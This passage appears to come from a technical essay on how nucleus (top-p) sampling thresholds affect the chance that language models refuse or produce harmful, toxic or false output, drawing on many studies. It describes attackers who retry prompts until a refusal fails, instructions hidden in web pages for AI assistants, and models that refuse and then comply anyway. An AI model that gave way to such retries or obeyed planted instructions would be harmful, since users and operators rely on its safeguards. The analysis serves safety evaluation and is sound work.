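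Chouldechova and colleagues found signs of this kind of spread when they varied temperature, not p, on 100 malicious prompts. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. A reader who saw only the average would have thought that temperature hardly mattered.

### Exploitability depends on the attacker

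Exploitability is the probability that a particular adversary achieves a particular goal using the best strategy available to them. The same model can be highly exploitable by one adversary and not at all by another. An average over ordinary use is a poor guide to exploitability, because adversaries choose their prompts to cause harm.

This follows how cryptographers define security. Blocki and colleagues call a scheme secure if no strategy gives an attacker more than a stated chance of winning within a fixed number of guesses. They assume the attacker knows how the scheme works and knows personal details about the user, so that the scheme's security doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. The NIST taxonomy similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

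Jailbreaking is only one goal an attacker might have. In slides on NIST's work, Vassilev lists four: disrupting access to a system, making its output incorrect, extracting private information about the training data or the model, and misusing the system by getting around its owner's restrictions.

For decoding settings, three facts about the adversary matter most:

- **What they know.** A member of the public may see only the chat window. Others know the decoding settings or can change them. Someone who has downloaded an open model can compute its next-token distribution exactly and rehearse an attack in private.
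- **How many attempts they have.** Blocki and colleagues contrast a website that locks an account after three wrong guesses with a stolen file on which an attacker can keep guessing until the money runs out. A chatbot provider that suspends accounts for suspicious requests resembles the website, and a downloaded model resembles the stolen file.
- **Whether they need one success or many.** A person who wants dangerous instructions needs them only once and can discard any number of refusals. A scammer who hides instructions in a web page, hoping that other people's AI assistants will follow them, may get a single attempt at each victim and needs a large share of those attempts to work.

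A single-attempt risk of 2% is therefore a serious weakness if an attacker can retry freely and needs only one success, but it would give the scammer a poor return. A model can also be unsafe without being exploitable. A model that occasionally gives a wrong dose at random harms ordinary users, even if no attacker can cause the error on demand.

### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four imaginary models that receive the same harmful prompt. The first three have one fixed wording for each decision, and the fourth picks evenly among 1,000 wordings of a refusal. The last column assumes attempts are independent.

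| Behavior | Two texts match | Two decisions match | Single-attempt risk | At least one harmful answer in 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always complies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complies once in fifty times | 96.1% | 96.1% | 2% | 63.6% |
| Always refuses, in varied words | 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model that always refuses soon becomes predictable to its operator, testers and attackers. This predictability doesn't help an attacker get harmful content, but it might help one disrupt the service. For example, if an assistant refuses whenever it sees a certain request, an attacker could hide that request in a document to stop the assistant from summarizing the document.

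The model that always complies is just as predictable to all three, which helps the attacker because the first attempt is certain to work. It could still count as safe in ordinary use, since if only one ordinary prompt in 10,000 asks for something harmful and every other answer is harmless, the average risk is 0.01%. That low average doesn't protect against someone who deliberately sends a harmful prompt.

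For the model that complies once in fifty times, an operator with a million logged responses to the prompt can expect about 20,000 harmful ones. That estimate will rarely be off by more than a few hundred, but nobody can predict which responses will be harmful. A tester who samples 20 responses has a two-in-three chance of seeing only refusals, the same result the model that always refuses would produce. The tester would need 149 responses for a 95% chance of catching even one failure. In Larsen's data, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the decision established by repeated sampling 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.

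A model that refuses 98% of an attacker's attempts looks very predictable, and the entropy of its decision to refuse or comply is only 0.14 bits. The attacker can't predict which attempt will succeed, but doesn't need to if they can retry. On average, the first success comes on the fiftieth attempt.

Of the four models, the one with varied refusals has the least predictable text but one of the most predictable decisions. A tester comparing exact wordings would report a change almost every time, while one comparing decisions would report none. The variety does not make the model safer. If it always complied instead, in 1,000 different wordings, every response would be harmful, and a filter that blocked one known text would miss the other 999. For the refusing model, lowering p until only ten equally likely refusals remained would raise the chance of a matching text from 0.1% to 10% and leave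 the rest of the row unchanged.

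## When cutting the tail removes harm and when it concentrates it

Lowering p removes some tokens that might have led to harm, but it also makes every remaining token more likely, including any harmful ones. Whether the risk of a harmful response rises or falls depends on where the harmful tokens rank by probability.

### The condition for a single step

Suppose that the first token of a response decides whether the response is harmful. Let H be the set of tokens that lead to harm and V the nucleus. Before the cut, the risk is P(H), the total probability of the tokens in H. After the cut, only harmful tokens inside the nucleus can appear, and rescaling divides their probability by the kept mass:

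P′(H) = P(H and V)/P(V), where P(V) = p′

This is the conditional probability of harm given that the token is in the nucleus, written P(H | V). *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) uses a procedure that makes the effect easier to see and has exactly the same output distribution as nucleus sampling. The procedure draws a token from the full distribution and keeps it if it is in the nucleus. Otherwise, it discards the token and draws again from the nucleus. The cut therefore matters only when the first draw lands in the tail, which happens with probability 1 − p′.

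Each discarded draw would have been harmful with probability P(H | tail), and its replacement is harmful with probability P(H | V). The change in risk is therefore

P′(H) − P(H) = (1 − p′) × [P(H | V) − P(H | tail)]

Cutting the tail lowers the risk exactly when harmful tokens hold a larger share of the tail's probability than of the nucleus's, and raises it when they hold a smaller share. Comparing the tail with the whole distribution gives the same result, because the whole distribution is a weighted average of the tail and the nucleus. A tail with thousands of harmful tokens can still be safer than the nucleus if harmless tokens hold most of its probability.

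One cut can change the risk by at most 1 − p′, since the difference in brackets is at most 1. With p = 0.95, that is at most five percentage points in either direction. The cut also can't multiply the risk by more than 1/p′, so at this threshold a risk of 2% could rise to at most 2.1%.

Truncation removes all of the risk only if every harmful token falls in the tail, which requires their total probability to be at most 1 − p′. A total that low doesn't guarantee removal, because the cut depends on rank. Suppose one refusal has a probability of 0.60, a complying opening has 0.04, and 36 other refusals have 0.01 each. The complying opening ranks second, so p = 0.95 keeps it and drops five of the rare refusals, which raises the risk from 4% to 4.2%.

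The same reasoning applies to any two thresholds. Lowering p from 0.95 to 0.8 removes the tokens that are in the wider nucleus but not in the narrower one. The risk falls if those tokens are more harmful than the wider nucleus as a whole.

### Three invented prompts

The three distributions below are invented. Each lists the possible openings of a response to a harmful prompt and treats each opening as a single token.

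- **Usually refused:** three refusals have probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.05, a complying opening has 0.02, and a harmless remainder has 0.01.
- **Usually answered:** a complying opening has 0.55, two refusals have 0.30 and 0.10, and a harmless remainder has 0.05.
- **Close call:** a refusal has 0.45, a complying opening has 0.40, and two more refusals have 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold p | Usually refused | Usually answered | Close call |
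| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 55% | 40% |
| 0.98 | 2.02% | 55% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 64.7% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 47.1% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

For the usually refused prompt, the refusals have a total probability of 0.97 and rank above the complying opening. Any p up to 0.97, including the common setting of 0.95, therefore removes the complying opening. People who say a lower p is safer have this situation in mind. At p = 0.98, only the harmless remainder drops out, and the risk rises very slightly.

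For the prompt that the model usually answers, every token the cut removes is harmless. At p = 0.9 the cut removes the remainder, and the risk is 0.55/0.95, or 57.9%. At p = 0.8 it also removes the rarer refusal, and the risk rises to 0.55/0.85, or 64.7%. When p is 0.55 or lower, no refusal remains and the model always complies.

The close call shows both patterns. Lowering p first removes the rarer refusals, which raises the risk from 40% to 47.1%. The risk stays there until p reaches 0.45, when the complying opening is cut and the risk falls to zero. A tester who compared p = 1 with only one lower setting could therefore conclude that lowering p raises the risk (at p = 0.8) or reduces it (at p = 0.4).

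Risk therefore stays constant while p moves between two running totals and changes only when a token enters or leaves the nucleus. As p falls, each harmless token that drops out raises the risk if any harmful token remains, and each harmful token that drops out lowers it unless only harmful tokens remain. With a long list of candidates, the risk can rise and fall several times.

At the lowest thresholds, only the most probable token is left, so the risk is either 0 or 100%. That token may not represent what the model does most often, because the probability of refusing can be split among different wordings. If three refusal openings had probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 and a complying opening had 0.40, the model would refuse 60% of the time without a cut and never at p = 0.4.

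Such a split is less likely in a model that nearly always refuses in the same words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5, under greedy decoding, began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". Uniform wording concentrates the probability of refusing in one sequence of tokens, which helps keep the refusal at the top of the ranking.

The effect of p on average risk also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 95% of harmful prompts behave like the usually refused one and 5% like the usually answered one. The average risk is 4.65% at p = 1 and 2.9% at p = 0.9, because the cut eliminates the small risk on most prompts. It then rises to 3.2% at p = 0.8 and 5% at p = 0.5, as the model becomes certain to comply with the rest. A moderate cut is safest for this mix, but it still makes a harmful answer more likely for someone who deliberately sends prompts the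 model usually answers.

### From one token to a whole response

Even a small tail matters over many steps. If the nucleus keeps 95% of the probability at each of 100 steps, a response sampled without a cut stays inside the nucleus throughout with a probability of

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.0059

or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% of unrestricted responses contain at least one token that nucleus sampling would have excluded. Some of those tokens change only the wording, while others may send the response in a different direction.

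The sequences that remain become much more likely, because the rescaling factors of 1/p′ multiply from step to step. If the kept mass is 0.90 at each of 20 steps, a particular 20-token sequence that lies wholly inside the nucleus becomes

1/0.90²⁰ = 8.2

times as likely as before. This applies equally to refusals and harmful instructions. It doesn't mean that the total risk grows 8.2 times, since every other sequence inside the nucleus gains too.

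Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, study this product of factors and call it the local normalization distortion. If the product were the same for every sequence inside the nucleus, the rule would preserve their relative probabilities. In practice the product varies, because some sequences pass through uncertain steps where the cut removes a lot of probability, and others through steps where it removes almost none.

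This unevenness can change the ranking of whole texts. Suppose p is 0.95 and the model's first token is A with probability 0.52 or B with probability 0.48, so the nucleus contains both. After A, two continuations have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, and both stay in the nucleus. After B, one continuation has probability 0.95 and the rest are cut, which raises its probability to 1. Before the cut, the most likely text starting with A has probability 0.468, and the most likely one starting with B has 0.456. After the cut, the first still has 0.468, but the second overtakes it with 0.48.

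*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares this step-by-step rescaling with an alternative that discards every text containing an excluded token and then rescales the remaining texts together. Under the alternative, the one-step condition applies exactly to whole responses, so harm falls if the discarded responses are more harmful than average. With nucleus sampling, discarding such responses doesn't necessarily reduce harm.

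In another invented case, p is 0.9 and a model begins by refusing or complying with equal probability. If it refuses, it continues harmlessly and never leaves the nucleus. If it complies, one continuation has a probability of 90% and always leads to harm. Rare continuations share the other 10% and lead to harm 60% of the time. Without a cut, complying leads to harm 96% of the time, so the total risk is 48%.

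The responses that nucleus sampling removes are more likely to be harmful than the average response (60% versus 48%). Deleting them and rescaling all the other responses together would lower the risk to 47.4%. Nucleus sampling raises it to 50% because it gives all the probability of the rare continuations to the harmful continuation of the same opening, and none to the refusals. The condition therefore has to be checked at each step, among the continuations of the text so far.

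Gareev and colleagues prove that, for texts of at most T tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two methods' distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most T × log(1/p). This limit is proportional to T and is 13.5 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95.

Rescaling whole texts instead is difficult because calculating the total probability of all the remaining texts is generally infeasible. The researchers approximated it by generating 500 candidates in sequence and accepting or rejecting each one according to its probability. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the resulting text in most cases resembled human writing less than text from ordinary nucleus and top-k sampling did. This suggests that the distortion from step-by-step rescaling improves text quality, but the researchers didn't test for harm.

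### How much probability the cut removes in practice

The calculations that assume a kept mass of 0.95 or 0.90 at every step give close to the largest effect those thresholds can have, because the nucleus contains whole tokens and so usually keeps more than p. About half the steps in Wang and colleagues' mathematics responses were nearly certain, and at those steps the kept mass would be above 0.998 at any ordinary threshold. Yang and colleagues found that there is also little to cut at the start of an instruction-trained model's response.

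A few uncertain steps can account for most of the cases where an unrestricted sample leaves the nucleus. Suppose that in a 100-token response, the nucleus keeps 99.9% of the probability at 80 steps and 96% at the other 20. An unrestricted sample would stay inside the nucleus for the whole response 41% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the nucleus kept 95% at every step. The 80 nearly certain steps alone would give 92%, so the other 20 cause most of the departures.

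Khanbayov and Kurban's measurements show a similar gap between thresholds and kept masses. They compared p = 0.98 with p = 0.99 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, over 256 tokens of answers to school mathematics problems. They paired the samples so that both settings produced identical text until a token fell between the two cutoffs. They estimated that 43.7% of the pairs would diverge, compared with 93% if each step had kept exactly 98% or 99% of the probability.

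They also prove that the probability of diverging is an upper limit on how much the rate of any yes-or-no outcome, such as a correct or harmful answer, can change between two settings. Between keeping 0.95 of the mass at each step and making no cut, the limit over 100 steps is 99.4 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points over 1,024 tokens would require the two settings' kept masses to differ by only about 0.01% per step on average.

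However, texts can diverge without a change in outcome. Accuracy at p = 0.98 and p = 0.99 differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the uncertainty. In a comparison of p = 0.95 with min-p at a fraction of 0.05, 93.5% of the pairs had diverged by 1,024 tokens, but accuracy at 256 tokens differed by only 1.7 points. Across eight pairs of settings, the difference in accuracy never exceeded 2.4% of the limit.

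These were mathematics questions, sent without the usual chat formatting. Different texts often reach the same correct answer, just as two refusals can differ only in wording. But a single early token may matter more to a refusal than to a calculation, so direct measurement is needed to tell whether refusals are as stable as mathematical answers.

### Responses that change direction

So far, the one-step model has assumed that the opening token determines whether a response is harmful. This is a reasonable approximation for a model like Qwen2.5, whose refusals nearly all begin the same way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* also reports that the refusal takes shape inside the network before its wording does. When the researchers read out the top prediction at each of the model's 28 layers, "sorry" first appeared at layer 22 or 23.

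Other responses change direction after they begin. *WildGuard* (2024), a set of moderation tools, has a labeling category called "refusal then compliance" for responses in which a model declines and then answers anyway, and it doesn't count them as refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, describes the opposite case, in which a model discusses the request in some detail before showing any sign of refusing. A tester who judged only the first token would mislabel both kinds.

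To allow for this, let h(x) be the probability that a response becomes harmful after it begins with token x. The risk is then

R = Σ P′(x) h(x)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the nucleus. Dropping the tail lowers the risk if the average of h over the tail is higher than the average over the whole distribution, provided the values of h stay the same.

For the usually refused prompt, suppose that 1% of responses that begin with a refusal eventually comply, and that 90% of responses that begin by complying are harmful. Without truncation, the risk of a harmful response is 2.8%. Sampling at p = 0.95 removes the complying opening, but a 1% risk remains because some refusals still turn into answers.

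The values of h don't stay the same, because the threshold applies to later tokens too. For example, a response that has started to refuse might have, at each of the next 20 steps, a 97% chance of continuing to refuse and a 3% chance of turning to compliance. The chance that it turns at some point is 46% without a cut and zero with p = 0.95.

The same arithmetic can work against safety. If the response has started to comply and has a 3% chance per step of switching to a refusal, it does so 46% of the time without a cut and never with p = 0.95. In both cases, the lower threshold keeps the response on its initial course.

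Training may make it particularly hard for a model to return to a refusal once it has started a harmful response. Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's predictions for the later tokens of a harmful answer much less than for the first few, so a token that would turn the answer back into a refusal may well be rare enough to fall in the tail. Yang and colleagues tested base models, which have had no instruction or safety training. When a base model's response started with a short phrase in the style of an instruction-trained model, its effective number of choices dropped quickly. The researchers suggest that words such as "Sure" lead to sequences with few plausible alternatives. If the same happens after a model starts to comply with a harmful request, even a mild cut could remove the remaining tokens that lead back to a refusal.

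## The argument that a lower threshold prevents errors

A chatbot can harm people who ask it nothing dangerous, for instance by inventing a fact about a medicine or insulting someone who wanted a story. The usual argument for a low p is that it prevents such errors. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" With a low temperature and a low p, the model answers only "Paris". With high values of both, it adds that some people consider Lyon a cultural capital, which is more creative but possibly speculative.

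Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Tokens in the tail are wrong more often than tokens in the nucleus.
2. One wrong token misleads the model about what should come next.
3. The result is text that is false, toxic or incoherent.
4. A lower p removes more of the tail, so it makes the output safer.

Under the one-step condition, cutting the tail reduces harm only if the tail is more harmful than the nucleus, not just less probable.

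### Are unlikely tokens worse?

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to distrust unlikely tokens. It proves that discarding every token below a certain probability can guarantee that all the remaining ones have a nonzero true probability, meaning a person might write them at that point.

Suppose the model never gives a token less than some fraction c of its true probability. With c = 0.95, a token that people would write 10% of the time gets at least 9.5% from the model. If people would never write a certain token next, its true probability is zero, and the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1. The model therefore gives the other tokens at least c in total, which leaves at most 1 − c for the impossible token. A rule that discards every token with a model probability of 1 − c or less therefore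 discards all the impossible ones. In the paper's notation, c is exp(−δ), where δ is the model's largest underestimate of any token's log probability.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about c. The cutoff is 5% when c is 0.95 but 50% when c is 0.5, and at most one token can exceed 50%. Without assuming that the model is accurate, Finlayson and colleagues derive only one value for c, the smallest probability the model gives to any token. That probability is close to zero in a large vocabulary, so the cutoff would be close to 100%. A practical cutoff requires a much more accurate model, and nobody can check c directly because the true distribution is unknown.

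Nucleus sampling also fits the theorem poorly, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. The method has no fixed cutoff, only an implicit one set by the least likely token it keeps. In a nucleus of 1,000 tokens, that token can't have a probability above 0.1%. Lowering p shrinks the nucleus and raises the implicit cutoff, so the theorem lends some support to a lower p, but it doesn't establish how low p must be.

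A token can have a high probability under the true distribution and still begin a false statement. The researchers use internet text as a stand-in for that distribution, and people on the internet often repeat myths, so at best the theorem rules out words that nobody would write.

A cutoff can't remove a bad token that the model ranks above a good one without removing the good one too. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these ranking errors to the model's output layer, which computes tens of thousands of probabilities from a much shorter vector, so it can't produce every possible distribution. They designed a rule that uses the layer's weights to identify tokens that might have a true probability of zero. In an example with three tokens, the rule rejects one with a probability of 33% and keeps one with 17%. In tests on GPT-2, though, no sampling rule did best at every model size.

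Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2025), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, measured how many unnecessary tokens different rules let in. They arranged sentences from about 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles in a tree, which let them look up every word that follows a given opening. For each of 593 openings, they found how far down the model's ranking a rule must go to include all of those words. If that takes L tokens and the rule keeps n, then

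Recall = n/L, up to a maximum of 1

Risk = n/L − 1, or 0 if that is negative

For example, if L is 50, a rule that keeps 20 tokens has a recall of 0.4 and a risk of 0, while one that keeps 100 has a recall of 1 and a risk of 1. For each of seven models, the researchers then searched for the value of p that gave a chosen average risk.

| Average risk | Threshold p | Average recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
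| 1 | 0.54–0.66 | 15–19% |
| 5 | 0.74–0.85 | 22–32% |
| 15 | 0.86–0.94 | 33–47% |

Lowering p from around 0.9 to around 0.6 therefore removes most of the excess candidates, but also more than half of the useful ones kept at the higher threshold. The risk also varies much more between openings with top-p sampling than with top-k sampling. At an average risk of 5, its standard error was about four times as large, probably because the nucleus includes a very large number of tokens wherever the distribution is flat.

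This measure of risk depends on which words follow an opening in Wikipedia, not on harm, so it can count a good word as bad or accept one that begins a false sentence. It also counts tokens regardless of their probability, so a hundred extra candidates that the model would almost never draw raise it as much as a hundred likely ones. It leaves out bad tokens that rank above the last good one, on the grounds that truncation can't solve that problem.

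### Does one bad token spoil the rest?

Small risks at each step add up over a long response, even if the mistakes are independent. The second premise is that each mistake also makes further ones more likely.

The evidence that one error leads to another is mostly indirect. *REAL Sampling* (2024), which proposes a decoding method for factual text, cites earlier work for the claim that hallucination, the invention of false content, becomes more likely as a model writes more. But longer text would contain more errors even if none of them affected the next. When the researchers scored three sentences per response instead of one, the comparison between decoding methods gave similar results.

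Some changes in a response's direction are harmless. In Khanbayov and Kurban's mathematics experiments, different cutoffs usually led to different texts but almost equally accurate answers. An unlikely token, such as the "wait" or "however" that Wang and colleagues found at uncertain steps, can also help correct a response that has gone wrong.

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes some hallucinations to random errors from sampling too freely and others to a highly likely token that leads to a wrong continuation, especially with greedy decoding or beam search. So even if the second premise is true, it supports a lower p only when the token that leads to the error is in the tail.

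### False statements

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested how decoding affects factual accuracy. They had models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters continue true and false statements, then compared the text with Wikipedia. Their main measure was the share of named entities, such as people and places, that didn't appear in the relevant article. On 200 continuations, this measure correlated fairly well with an expert's fact-checking (−0.77) and less well with a majority vote that included two non-experts (−0.46).

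Greedy decoding made fewer errors than nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 at every model size, and repeated itself far more. Lee and colleagues point out that one wrong word can make a sentence false, for instance by changing a birth year from 1961 to 1962. To keep some variety without as many errors, they proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers the threshold as each sentence proceeds:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

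Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third, and reaches the floor at the twelfth. It resets to 0.9 at the start of each sentence. The idea is that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but only a few words can truthfully complete "Samuel Witwer's father is a".

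The results below are for continuations of true statements. Variety is the number of distinct four-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Model | Decoding | Entity errors | Repetitive texts | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| 1.3 billion | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
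| 530 billion | Greedy | 20.9% | 15.9% | 0.08 |
| 530 billion | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.90 |

Factual-nucleus sampling removed most of the extra errors that came with p = 0.9. The researchers also ran ordinary nucleus sampling at six thresholds from 0.9 to 0.3. For the same amount of variety, factual-nucleus sampling always made fewer errors, which suggests that where in a sentence the threshold is lowered matters, as well as how much it is lowered on average.

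These results support the argument for a lower p, but Lee and colleagues also give a counterexample. They gave the largest model the false statement "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol." Under greedy decoding, it repeated the claim for too much red meat, sugar, fat and processed food. Repetition, the standard objection to a very low threshold, thus multiplied a false health claim. The objection is weaker for larger models, because the share of greedy texts that were repetitive fell from 59% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest.

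Zhou and colleagues also varied p and obtained less favorable results. They tested GPT-2 XL on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a misconception, and Llama-2-7B on programming and school mathematics. They used the three thresholds that gave each model average risks of 1, 5 and 15.

| Test | Greedy | Low p | Middle p | High p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (p = 0.57, 0.75, 0.86) | 33.8% | 35.5% | 37.8% | 38.9% |
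| HumanEval, programming (p = 0.54, 0.77, 0.90) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| MBPP, programming (same p) | 24.0% | 21.5% | 21.1% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, mathematics (same p) | 13.2% | 14.1% | 8.7% | 11.7% |

On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell as p fell, and unrestricted sampling scored 42.1%, higher than any of the three thresholds. Zhou and colleagues blame excessive truncation. Another likely reason is that a popular misconception is often the most probable answer, so a lower threshold favors it. The programming and mathematics scores show no consistent pattern. They are averages of only three runs, which differed widely in some cases. All these results come from models that are weak by current standards.

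Few recent experiments vary p and measure factual errors. *TPC* (2025), which tests ways to reduce hallucination in models that describe images, includes one. Accuracy stayed stable as p rose from 0.05 to 0.5, then declined as p approached 1. The initial stability is unsurprising, since *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) found that the nucleus often held a single token even at thresholds of 0.7 to 0.95. Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice results also support lowering p, mainly for small models and those without instruction training.

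Other studies compare decoding methods or vary temperature. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reports that greedy decoding and beam search hallucinate less than top-p, top-k and unrestricted sampling. This agrees with Lee and colleagues but doesn't show what happens between p = 0.9 and p = 0.5. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a trade-off in which low temperature gives accurate but repetitive text and high temperature gives more novelty and more fabrication, especially about rare facts.

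### Toxic text

The clearest test of how p affects toxicity is an old one, *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022). Xu, He and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 Large and CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using 5,000 ordinary story prompts and 5,000 prompts chosen for being highly toxic. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector.

On the story prompts, toxicity increased only when p rose above 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. The researchers conclude that the toxic tokens were mostly in the last 10% or 20% of the distribution. They also found that GPT-2's distribution was flatter than that of its training text, so rare toxic words came up more often than they should have. Lowering p to 0.9 or 0.8 reduces toxicity here, but lowering it further brings no added benefit.

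On the toxic prompts, however, a lower p gave more toxic text. When a prompt already contains abuse, the most likely continuation is more abuse, so lowering p removes milder alternatives. Both results match the one-step condition.

Xu and colleagues recommend p between 0.8 and 0.9 for creative writing but conclude that decoding settings alone can't make toxicity acceptably low. They got larger reductions by training a second copy of GPT-2 on toxic text and favoring the words that this copy found unlikely. With top-k sampling at k = 10, this lowered the average toxicity score from 21.6 to 14.0 on story prompts and from 49.2 to 26.1 on toxic ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Neither GPT-2 nor CTRL has the safety training of a current chat model, and comparable recent tests that vary p seem to be rare. (Whether a trained model refuses a harmful request is a different question, on which *SafeChain*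 (2025) found no significant effect of p in reasoning models.)

### Random and systematic errors

Much of the conflict in this evidence comes from treating two kinds of error as one. A random error occurs when the model gives the right answer the highest probability but samples a wrong one. A systematic error occurs when the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. Truncation reduces random errors, but when an error is systematic it can exclude the right answer, so resampling cannot correct it.

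Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.1. Without truncation, it errs 70% of the time. At p = 0.9, the least likely answer is removed and the model errs two-thirds of the time. At p = 0.5, only the most likely answer remains, so the model always errs. If the most likely answer were the right one, the same threshold would remove every error.

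A lower p can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making some of them inevitable. For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 60% and 40% to the two possible answers to each of 100 questions, and the likelier answer is correct for 60 of them. At p = 1, the model errs 40% of the time on those 60 questions and 60% of the time on the other 40, for an average of 48 errors. At p = 0.5, it always chooses the likelier answer and makes exactly 40 errors. These are always on the same 40 questions, each of which it would have had a 40% chance of answering correctly at p = 1.

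If the likelier answer is correct for only 40 questions, lowering p increases the errors from 52 to 60. In this example, a low threshold helps when the likelier answer is correct for more than half of the questions. That may be why greedy decoding did well on Lee and colleagues' entity test and badly on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to attract false answers.

Instruction-trained models can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The versions without instruction training each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. The size of the increase is uncertain, since for Qwen3-8B it is 35-fold in one of the paper's comparisons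 and tenfold in another.

They then sampled ten new responses for each of 1,000 of these confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, the false answer persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. Adding a cut at p = 0.9 barely changed these rates, to 67.8% and 71.9%. The correct answer appeared in only about 6% to 7% of cases with or without the cut. These figures apply only to errors chosen for their confidence and should be treated as rough. For such confident answers, p = 0.9 should usually leave only one candidate at each step, so one would expect the errors to persist more often than they did.

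Huang and colleagues also checked where the correct answer ranked when the model was confidently wrong. On questions about mostly obscure subjects, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen. On more familiar subjects, the median ranks were 6 and 5. The first premise is backwards for these questions, because the wrong token is at the top and the right one is in the tail. A higher p wouldn't help much either, because it would admit many other wrong tokens along with the right one.

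Systematic errors also occur in tasks with no single right answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asks models to draw values from a specified distribution, such as one in which every number is equally likely. The models' draws failed statistical tests of whether they matched the distribution. The researchers tried eight thresholds from 1 to 0.1, along with various temperatures and values of k, but none corrected the failure.

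Defenders of a low threshold can reply that a repeatable error is easier to find. In the example with 100 questions, a tester who asks each question once at p = 0.5 will discover all 40 errors. At p = 1, the same tester would miss many of the questions the model sometimes gets wrong. This is an advantage for questions that the tester thinks to ask and already knows the answers to.

In everyday use, however, the correct answer may be unknown, and disagreement between samples can be the only sign of an error. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* recommends asking a model the same question several times at a moderate temperature and taking the most common answer. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, ten unrestricted samples will usually include other answers. At p = 0.5, all ten give the wrong answer, and their agreement looks like evidence that it is true.

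*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured a mild version of this effect by sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 1. All ten answers were similar enough to count as one for 28.5% of questions without top-p sampling, 30.0% at p = 0.95 and 33.5% at p = 0.9, so much of the agreement was present without top-p sampling. The last figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the increase may be due to chance.

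Further training can correct a model that gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one, which truncation can't do. Lee and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, adding each article's title to its sentences and concentrating the training on the second half of each sentence. At p = 0.9, entity errors fell from 52.4% to 31.6%, a larger drop than factual-nucleus sampling achieved on the original model. Combining the two methods lowered the rate to 23.6%.

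## Whether refusals hold when decoding settings change

Lowering p can exclude a rare compliant opening or a rare refusal, and experiments on chat models are needed to find out which happens more often. Most such experiments varied temperature instead, but their results are still relevant to p because both settings approach greedy decoding as they fall towards zero.

### Consistent decisions can be harmful

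Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four instruction-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed gives new draws. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k. Another language model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

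The table gives the share of requests for which the five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

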